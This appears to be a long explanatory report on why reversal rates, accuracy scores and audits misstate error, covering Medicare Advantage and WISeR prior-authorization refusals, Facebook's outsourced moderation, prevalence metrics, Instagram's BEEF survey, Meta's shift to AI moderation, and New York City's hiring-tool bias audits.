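The Senate staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care in facilities after a hospital stay in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022.

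The company's refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. These requests are a small part of the total, so even a large increase in their refusal rate can have little effect on the overall rate. If they made up 2% of all requests, a rise of 14 percentage points would add only 0.28 points. The government collected only overall figures, so it couldn't have seen the increase. The Senate staff recommended that insurers report refusals for each type of care.

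The evidence that software caused the increase is weaker. Refusals for nursing facilities rose most after naviHealth began handling those requests, and a 2022 presentation described staff using nH Predict to find the "optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. The company also says only human reviewers can issue a final refusal. The investigators did not establish what share of the refusals, if any, came from nH Predict.

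They found clearer evidence about another UnitedHealthcare model, which sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that needed a reviewer. In early tests, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, the extra refusals were due to evidence against coverage that the original reviewers had missed. This is plausible, since a good tool should change some decisions. But reviewers can also miss evidence in a patient's favour, and a fair test would have to look for both.

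The documents show that savings influenced CVS's choice of software. The company calculated in 2019 that refusing requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million the previous year. When it tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought should be refused. In 2022 it shelved a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

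None of these figures measures patients' health. Some studies have found that Medicare Advantage members get less care after a hospital stay than people in traditional Medicare but do as well or better, so less care is not always harmful. But those studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate climbed.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that nH Predict overrode doctors' judgment. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in federal court* also reports allegations that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, and that patients had to pay up to $70,000 themselves to continue their care. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

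In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth honoured its contracts with members and dealt with them in good faith, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The families could therefore win by showing that the company broke a promise about how it makes decisions, even if no one measures how often the tool was wrong.

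The case was still in its pre-trial stages in late 2026. In March a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. UnitedHealth has asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits courts' power to award damages that would in effect change a rate filed with a regulator. The families object in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, that the deadline for new defences passed more than a year earlier.

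### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Critics of nH Predict often cite a reversal rate of more than 90% on appeal, and some treat it as a claim about all refusals. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, lists the figure as a reversal rate but also includes the phrase "documented error rates exceeding 90%". The reversal rate covers only the refusals that patients appealed, and they appealed fewer than 10% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2022.

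Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 refusals. Patients appeal 80 and win 72, a reversal rate of 90%. Even if every appeal is decided correctly, the overall error rate still depends on the other 920 refusals, which nobody has checked.

| Wrong refusals among the 920 | Wrong refusals in total | Error rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 130 | 13% | 90% |
| 460 | 532 | 53% | 90% |
| 828 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

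The lowest of these error rates matches the best available estimate. The inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of refusals from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests should have been approved under Medicare's rules. That would be almost 85,000 wrong refusals in a year. The estimate covers all types of care, and the inspector general listed stays in post-acute facilities among the types most likely to be wrongly refused, so the error rate for the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit could be higher.

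People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. But an appeal also takes energy and often the help of a determined relative, so a confused patient who lives alone may have a very strong case and never file one. Some reversals happen because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision based on the documents available.

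An insurer can also lower its reversal rate without helping the people who don't appeal. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, and the documents don't show that the company used such a system. Suppose the insurer in the example predicts who will appeal and approves 70 of the 72 winning cases at the start. It now issues 930 refusals, faces 10 appeals and loses 2, so its reversal rate falls from 90% to 20%. Seventy people benefit, but if 13% of the original refusals were wrong, the 58 people who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal still go without care.

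### How Medicare's WISeR model works

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began to change this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model runs until the end of 2031. In each state, one technology company reviews requests for certain treatments, including implanted nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain, some knee and neck surgery, and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS excluded emergency care and tried to exclude treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

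According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can request approval in advance or treat the patient first. The company should answer an advance request within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. If the doctor treats the patient first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. In both cases, the company uses Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software can help with any decision, but a clinician must review a request before the company refuses it.

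After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. But the doctor can file a formal appeal only after providing the treatment, billing Medicare and having the claim denied. If the patient can't risk the bill, or the doctor won't, there is no denied claim to appeal. WISeR's appeal figures will therefore leave out most of the people who went without treatment.

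### What a refusal earns

CMS pays companies in its ACCESS model when patients improve, but it pays WISeR companies when requests fail. For each refusal that stands, the company receives

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when patients in the area have the treatment. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the company isn't paid for savings that Medicare would have made anyway. For a treatment with a $10,000 benchmark and a 3% discount, the company earns up to $2,425, but it earns nothing if it approves the treatment.

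The quality multiplier depends on a score for matters such as timeliness and accuracy. CMS checks accuracy through audits. A score of 85% or more earns full payment, 60% to 84% earns 95%, and anything lower earns 90%. At the lowest rate, the company in the example receives $2,182.50 per refusal. It could recover the whole deduction by issuing 112 lasting refusals instead of 100.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design rewards getting the decision right the first time. The company receives only one payment per patient and treatment, however often the doctor resubmits, and must pay for every review. It also loses the payment if the doctor wins on resubmission within 120 days or on appeal. These safeguards are real, but the company can gain much more from refusing a valid request than it loses. If a second review costs $50, the company loses $50 when the doctor resubmits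 and wins, and gains $2,425 when the doctor gives up. At that cost, refusing valid requests is profitable on average if more than about 2% of doctors give up.

The formula has two other gaps. A doctor who resubmits after 120 days starts a new request, so a refusal in January can still count as a saving even if the patient is approved in June. The payment also doesn't account for the care a patient gets instead. If a patient is denied an injection and then has surgery, Medicare may spend more in total and still pay the company for the averted injection.

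CMS can go further than the multiplier by withholding payments or removing a company from the model. That threat should deter carelessness better than a 10% deduction if CMS detects the problem and acts on it.

### The first months

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Two companies refused more than 20,000 prior authorization requests in the experiment's first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

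A company can also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents, so these refusals don't all mean that a reviewer judged the treatment unnecessary. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. On those figures, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first. Human review clearly mattered, but so many changed decisions also suggest that the first stage was too strict or that doctors didn't know what to submit.

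Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon and Zyter blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most or all of the problems.

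In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. Doctors in Ohio told CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited. Waiting for weeks is bad for patients even when the procedure is approved, though the survey is small and hospitals that dislike the extra paperwork have a reason to stress the worst cases. As Hanson notes, the CMS letters don't establish whether anyone lost care they needed.

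As of June, CMS had published no comprehensive data on approvals and delays, according to *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's Payer Issues). The model's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up its repeal, but the law that funds the model expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has approved a ban on spending for it.

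### The case for reviewing care

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by doing more, so their incentive is the opposite of insurers'. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit. Other patients and taxpayers cover that cost. The treatment can also harm the patient who receives it, since an unnecessary operation carries the same risks of infection and bleeding as a necessary one. CMS also cites a study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

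Review can reduce spending without obvious harm. When Medicare began requiring advance approval for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though Medicare refused some patients' requests. The evaluation is the best evidence for WISeR because it measured patients' outcomes as well as Medicare's savings.

The case for reviewing care is stronger than the case for paying WISeR's reviewers a quarter of the savings. Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. CMS could have hired the technology companies on the same terms and still benefited from any gain in speed or accuracy from their software. CMS presents the share of savings as a new approach to test, but WISeR introduces the software and the payment method together, so a comparison with other states can't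 separate their effects.

The savings may also be smaller than the share of useless care suggests. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the reviewed treatments, and that rising prices explain most of the growth. Advance approval doesn't lower prices, and CMS has changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide.

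### Telling avoided waste from denied need

A company's refusals, savings and reversals on appeal can look the same whether it is stopping useless operations or blocking necessary ones. In their June letter, members of Congress asked for waiting times, each company's refusal rate and the rate of appeals (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Those figures would show delays, but not whether the refusals were right.

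A random audit would be a better measure. Independent clinicians could review a sample of refusals and approvals without knowing which were which, then count the wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. CMS already audits insurers' decisions, so it could publish both error rates for each insurer and treatment. The same method would work for nursing-home stays that insurers cut short. But an audit can show only whether a decision followed the coverage rules, not whether the patient was better off.

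To find out whether the refused treatments were needed, someone has to follow the patients. CMS plans to monitor hospital stays, deaths and signs that a problem persists, such as new prescriptions for painkillers, but these don't currently affect what the companies earn. It could learn more by approving a random share of requests without review and comparing those patients with the reviewed group six months later. If reviewers refused 16% of requests, as in Texas, and emergency visits were 2 percentage points more common in the reviewed group, that would mean 12.5 extra visits for every 100 patients refused (2 ÷ 0.16), assuming the refusals caused the whole difference. Some of the harm might instead come from delays to patients who eventually got approval, which CMS would also want to know about. If pain and emergency visits were the same in both groups, the refused treatments were probably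 unnecessary.

CMS may already be able to run a rough version of this test in Ohio. Innovaccer, the company there, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. If it did, CMS could compare those patients with similar ones who applied later. The comparison should include patients whose doctors gave up after one refusal, because those patients never appear in the appeal figures and Innovaccer is paid for each of them.

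## Accuracy targets in outsourced content moderation

By 2019, Facebook was checking a random sample each week of the decisions its contractors' moderators made about which posts could stay on the site. These audits gave each moderator an accuracy score, and moderators could lose their jobs if theirs fell too low. But if only 2% of the posts in a sample are harmful, a moderator can score 98% without removing any of them.

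The platform is the buyer, and the contractor that employs the moderators is the vendor. The people moderation protects include a user who might come across a video of a killing, and the target of a threat, who may not use the platform at all. A bad decision can also hurt a user by removing a harmless post. None of these people has a say in the contract.

### From the platform to the moderator

The platform writes rules about what people may post. Software removes many of the posts that break them, and the contractor's moderators review a queue of other posts that users or software have flagged. For each post, a moderator decides whether it breaks a rule and, if so, selects which one.

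Service-level agreements for outsourced moderation usually set a target for accuracy, meaning the share of sampled decisions that an auditor agrees with. They also tend to set targets for turnaround time and the number of posts reviewed. These targets can conflict. A moderator who asks a colleague about an unclear post is more likely to get it right, but will review fewer posts that day.

The Irish Times' *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how Facebook came to outsource content moderation. In 2007 a settlement with New York's attorney general gave the company 24 hours to take down pornographic posts that users had flagged. Its own staff couldn't keep up, so it turned to contractors, who were cheaper than new employees. By 2021 the consulting firm Accenture was earning at least $500 million a year from Facebook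 for moderation and other services and employed more than a third of the 15,000 people who reviewed posts. Another firm, Cognizant, had a two-year contract worth $200 million, according to a former employee's account in CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*.

In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, a 2019 Facebook statement to staff, Osofsky wrote that the company's contracts required good facilities, wellness breaks and "resiliency support", and that Facebook reviewed each contractor's performance monthly and quarterly. He gave no accuracy targets. The figures for those targets come from journalists who interviewed the workers.

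### How Facebook audited Cognizant

Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant's site in Phoenix, Arizona. One of them, whom he calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Miguel had no quota, but managers asked for an explanation if his daily total fell into the 200s.

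Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's decisions each week. A second Cognizant employee, who earned $1 an hour more than Miguel, reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of those reviews. Removing a post that broke the rules still counted as an error if Miguel selected the wrong rule.

Cognizant's accuracy target in Phoenix was 95%, which it never met for long. Its score was around 92% in February 2019. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay summarises a second report by Newton, from that June, which gives a target of 98% for Cognizant's Tampa site. Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, calls the 98% contractual. Tampa also scored 92%, which made it Facebook's worst site in North America. Phoenix had scored about the same in February, so either it had improved since then or the two scores weren't comparable. The higher target may have applied only to Tampa, or Facebook may have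 raised it everywhere. Accenture workers told the New York Times that they could lose their jobs if they made mistakes more than 5% of the time, which matches the Phoenix target.

A weekly sample of 55 decisions is too small to judge one person fairly. Three errors put a moderator below 95%, and someone who is right 97% of the time would make at least three in about 23% of weeks. The sample is also too small to show how a moderator handles rare, serious cases. If 2% of the posts in Miguel's queue contained a serious threat, the sample would include about one in an average week and none in about a third of weeks.

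Miguel's more basic objection was that the score measured only whether he and the auditor agreed. If they both left up an obvious advertisement for heroin, the decision counted as accurate. Facebook's second check should have caught some of these mistakes, but the first auditor worked for the company that had to meet the target. Moderators also pressured auditors. One former auditor told Newton that moderators had confronted him in the car park five or six times in a year to make him change a ruling, and that he started bringing a gun to work.

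Even a perfect accuracy score would show only that moderators had followed Facebook's rules. A post calling for the sterilisation of autistic people stayed up because those rules treated race and gender as protected characteristics but not autism, and a moderator who removed it would have lowered their score.

The rules also changed almost daily. During breaking news, managers sometimes posted contradictory instructions, and six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of their feed. Every moderator Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged them from taking questions to Facebook. The accuracy target may have made this worse, because it penalised moderators for mistakes caused by confusing rules but gave Cognizant no reason to tell Facebook that the rules were confusing. A former moderator at Accenture said workers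 there risked a reprimand if they contacted Facebook directly. Facebook said anyone could raise concerns.

### The moderators' health and Cognizant's exit

Cognizant's moderators in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year. They had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day to recover from disturbing posts, and the company's counselling ended when they left the job. Several described panic attacks and other symptoms of trauma that continued after they left.

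A dozen interviews can't establish how common this was among 1,000 moderators. Facebook said the accounts did not reflect most contractors' daily experience, and five employees who spoke to Newton with their boss beside them said they felt safe and supported. Neither is much better evidence. A regular, confidential survey of moderators' health would have helped. Facebook measured moderators' accuracy every week but had only just begun testing such a survey when Newton visited.

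Cognizant announced in late 2019 that it would leave the content moderation business. *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations* (Newton, 2019) quotes a company statement saying that some of this work did not fit its strategy. The New York Times estimated that the company would lose at least $240 million in revenue and 6,000 jobs.

Accenture also considered ending its work for Facebook. Its chief executive ordered a review in 2019, and the firm began warning moderators in writing that the job could harm their mental health, but it kept Facebook as a client. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators. It had argued that it was not liable because other firms employed them. The next month, The Intercept (2020) reported that Accenture had added 48 minutes to the shifts of many of its North American moderators.

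### Accuracy when harmful posts are rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are harmful. Moderator A leaves every post up. Moderator B removes 18 of the harmful posts and 30 harmless ones.

| | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed, out of 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Harmless posts removed, out of 980 | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 96.8% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | No removals | 37.5% |
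| Score with severity weights | 49.5% | 93.4% |

Moderator A would meet the Tampa target and moderator B would miss it. Recall, the share of harmful posts a moderator removes, shows that A is useless. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, shows B's weakness, because most of the posts B removes are harmless.

The last row treats a missed harmful post as 50 times as bad as a wrong removal:

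score = 1 − (50 × harmful posts missed + harmless posts removed) ÷ (50 × 20 + 980)

The weight of 50 is arbitrary, but B comes out ahead with any weight above about 1.7. In closer cases, the result depends on the weight, which the platform chooses. According to Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*, a content policy chief at Meta, Facebook's parent company, testified in 2026 that leaving some rule-breaking posts up for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing a post by a high-profile account. A person threatened by one of those posts might choose the opposite weights.

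Real queues contain a larger share of posts that break the rules, because users or software have flagged them. If 300 of the 1,000 posts broke a rule, leaving everything up would score only 70%. But suppose 20 of those 300 are credible threats and the other 280 are spam or nudity. A moderator who misses all 20 threats and gets everything else right still scores 98%. A contract could prevent this by setting a minimum recall for each serious type of harm and requiring audits to include more of those cases than a random sample would.

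Accuracy also doesn't account for how many people see a post. Suppose two moderators each review 1,000 posts, 20 of them harmful, and each makes one mistake, leaving up a harmful post. Both score 99.9%. If every harmless post gets 100 views, a missed post with 10 views accounts for about 0.01% of all views on the posts left up, while one with 10,000 views accounts for about 9%.

### Prevalence

Facebook's main public measure did count views. Facebook (2019) defined prevalence as the number of times people see content that breaks its rules, relative to all the times they see any content. It compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing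 site Pinterest calculates it each day:

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ ÷ Σ Cⱼ

Cⱼ is the number of views of post j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post breaks a given rule and 0 if it doesn't.

Prevalence includes posts that nobody has reported or flagged. Such posts never reach a moderator, so an audit of moderators' decisions can't find them. It makes no difference to a user whether the software, the moderator or the queue was at fault.

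Violations are rare, so a simple random sample is an inefficient way to measure them. If 1,000 of a million views are of posts that break a rule, a sample of 1,000 views will contain about one violation. Pinterest uses a risk score from its safety software to sample more of the suspicious posts, then adjusts the estimate to correct for this. As a simplified example, suppose the software flags 20,000 views as risky, and these include 800 of the violations. Reviewers check 500 of the risky views and find about 20 violations, or 4%. Risky views are 2% of all views, so they add 4% × 2%, or 0.08 percentage points, to the estimated prevalence. A second sample, from the other 980,000 views, is used to estimate how many violations the software missed.

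Someone still has to label the sampled posts. Pinterest uses a large language model, which cuts the cost by about 95%, and has people check some of the labels. Small labelling errors can matter a great deal when violations are rare. The standard correction is

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

where r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless views that it wrongly labels as violations. If r is 90%, f is 1% and the measured prevalence is 1.5%, the true prevalence is only 0.56%. About two-thirds of the apparent violations are labelling errors. Pinterest tracks r and f but prefers not to build the correction into its main figure.

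Meta has had a similar problem with human labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training of the reviewers who label the samples. If so, users had probably been seeing more of this content than the earlier figures suggested.

### What Instagram's users reported

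In the summer of 2021 Instagram surveyed its users instead. In internal slides that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) explains that people have bad experiences even when no rule is broken. The survey, BEEF (Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework), covered 22 problems, from unwanted sexual advances and bullying to app crashes and too many advertisements. Instagram asked each user in a random sample whether each of five randomly chosen problems had happened in the last seven days.

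That week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The share was 54.1% among users aged 13 to 15 and 31.2% among those aged 45 or over. The overall figure is a poor measure of danger because it includes people whose only problem was seeing too many advertisements. It also understates how many people had any of the 22 problems, since nobody answered questions about all of them.

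The figures for individual problems are more useful. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said they had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. More boys than girls said they had been bullied (14.4% compared with 8.6%). Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that 19% of this age group had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. According to Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026), about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to.

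The age figures cover only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey, because age was the last question. People who reported a problem had to answer a series of questions about it first, which may have led more of them to give up.

The survey also had a control group, which many evaluations of digital products lack. Instagram compared ordinary users with a "holdout" group that had not received its recent wellbeing changes. Ordinary users were less likely to report disturbing violence and more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. This comparison is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because errors should largely cancel out if people in both groups exaggerate or misremember to the same extent.

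Arturo Béjar, a former Meta manager who had worked on child safety tools, argued that the gap between these answers and the low prevalence figures showed that Meta's definitions were wrong. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (afridaynews, 2023) reports his view that managers who had built careers on improving prevalence were not receptive to BEEF. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the idea of a conflict between the two measures absurd and said the company used both. He also objected that the survey was worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances (afridaynews, 2023). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys were "notoriously problematic".

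Some of the gap is simple arithmetic. Prevalence counts views, while BEEF counts people, and one person can have hundreds of views in a week. If the violations are spread at random,

share of people who see at least one = 1 − (1 − prevalence)ⁿ

where n is the number of views per person. With a prevalence of 0.05% and 400 views a week, 18% of people would see at least one violation. If the same violations reached only a few people, who saw ten each, the share would be 2%. A prevalence of 0.05% is compatible with either figure, so the gap alone doesn't prove that Meta's definitions were wrong.

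Béjar was still right that prevalence leaves out much of what users reported. A photo of a slim model can make a 14-year-old feel worse about herself without breaking any rule. Mosseri said most of the explicit images came in private messages, which Meta has privacy reasons not to review freely. In the survey, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted sexual advances got them in messages, and 93.8% of the advances came from strangers. Stone's point about definitions is fair for comparisons between countries, where people may understand the question differently. But only the recipient can judge whether an advance was unwanted, so a reviewer with a precise definition would not necessarily do better.

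### The survey and the 2026 trials

Reporters learned of the 19% figure in February 2026, when a court filing made part of Mosseri's deposition public. The survey slides had entered a court file two years earlier, in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. In March 2026 a jury there found that Meta had misled consumers about the risks its platforms posed to children. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* gives the damages as $375 million and reports that Meta planned to appeal.

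The case depended partly on what Meta knew and did not tell the public. Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* describes the jurors' checklist of alleged omissions, which included how common content about teen suicide was. An internal survey is relevant to that question, but the verdict doesn't show how much this one influenced the jury.

Béjar testified in August 2026 at a second trial, in California, where a coalition of state attorneys general accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use by young people. He said executives knew about significant harms and repeatedly failed to make changes that had a measurable effect (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026, *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*). He also said Meta's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark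 trial against Meta*). Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had continuously improved its tools for protecting children.

The lawsuits could discourage companies from running such surveys, because they might have to hand over embarrassing results. Regulators could remove the advantage of not asking by requiring every large platform to ask the same questions and publish the results.

### AI in place of contractors

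The Cognizant and Accenture arrangements described above have largely ended. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside firms, such as Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026), and promised to strengthen "our internal systems and workforce" instead (The Star, *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports a goal of more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

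This could spare thousands of people the work that traumatised some of Newton's interviewees. It also changes who sets and sees the targets. Journalists learned about the 95% and 98% figures from contractors' employees. When Meta uses its own AI, it is both buyer and vendor, so it can set an accuracy target without putting it in a contract.

Meta estimates precision, the share of removed content that actually broke its rules, by re-checking a sample of removals (*Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true, because if a platform removes 10 posts out of 10,000 and one removal is wrong, mistakes make up 10% of removals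 but only 0.01% of posts. A user whose post was removed will care more about the share of removals that were wrong.

A platform can improve its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. After Meta loosened its rules and enforcement in January 2025, it reported half as many mistakes, while violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Reports should therefore give precision alongside prevalence, as Meta's do.

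AI is also changing how Meta measures prevalence. The share of Facebook views that contained nudity or sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. But some of the fall could come from a change in measurement, because Meta had announced in March that it would use AI to help measure prevalence from its next reports onwards. If the two systems have similar weaknesses, the AI labeller may miss the same harmful posts as the AI moderator, and Meta will count them as harmless. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labelling model separate from its enforcement software and comparing the model's labels with those of human experts.

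Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the change had been "a mess". They complained that the AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations.

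Both accounts could be right, because the 13% is an average. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes, 900 on English posts and 100 on posts in other languages. If the AI makes 720 mistakes on English posts and 150 on the others, total mistakes fall by 13%, but mistakes on non-English posts rise by 50%.

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses this problem by requiring the largest platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would publish its global reports every six months to align with the European ones. An error rate under the Act still needs a clear denominator, since a share of removals and a share of all posts can differ a thousandfold, as in the example above. A low error rate for removals also would not show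 how many threats the software left up.

The Act also lets users go to certified out-of-court bodies to dispute the removal of their own posts or a platform's refusal to remove something they reported. The share of decisions that these bodies reverse helps identify the types of cases a platform often gets wrong. But like reversals of insurers' refusals, it covers only people who complain, so it can't serve as an error rate. In Instagram's survey, the most common response to a bad experience was to block or mute the other account, and a teenager who does only that doesn't appear in the dispute figures.

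## Bias audits that employers buy and job applicants depend on

When hiring software ranks a job applicant too low, the applicant usually gets a standard rejection email and can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision. New York City tried to help such applicants with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year.

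The employer buys the tool and, in most cases, the audit. An outside auditor should be more reliable than a vendor that scores its own product, as Spring Health does with VERA-MH. But the auditor is still paid by a company that wants a good result.

### What Local Law 144 requires

According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law covers software that uses AI, statistics or similar methods to assess people who have applied for a job or might be promoted. It applies to early screening as well as the final decision, but not to software that searches a bank of CVs for people to approach. The job must be based at or attached to an office in the city.

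The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. It does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Suppose two employers use the same tool. One gives its score 40% of the weight, and the CV and a written test 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, although an applicant to both would get the same score. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit.

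The employer must make sure an audit takes place, though the vendor can arrange one and share it with its customers. The auditor can't work for or have a financial interest in either company, and can't have helped to build or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors, and employers and vendors are free to choose and pay them.

The employer must then publish a summary on its website or link to one. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each sex and race category, and the results for each. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The employer doesn't have to offer them a human assessment instead, unless another law requires one.

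Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a bad audit result. An employer can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other laws still ban discrimination.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 76 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 38%. The impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76 for women.

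US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.76 would therefore invite questions, but neither it nor a ratio of 0.85 would prove whether the employer broke the law. Chance also affects the ratio, so a tool that gives every applicant a one-in-two chance of advancing will still advance fewer than 40% of a group of 40 about 8% of the time.

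Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This is easy to calculate but may have little to do with who gets an interview. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

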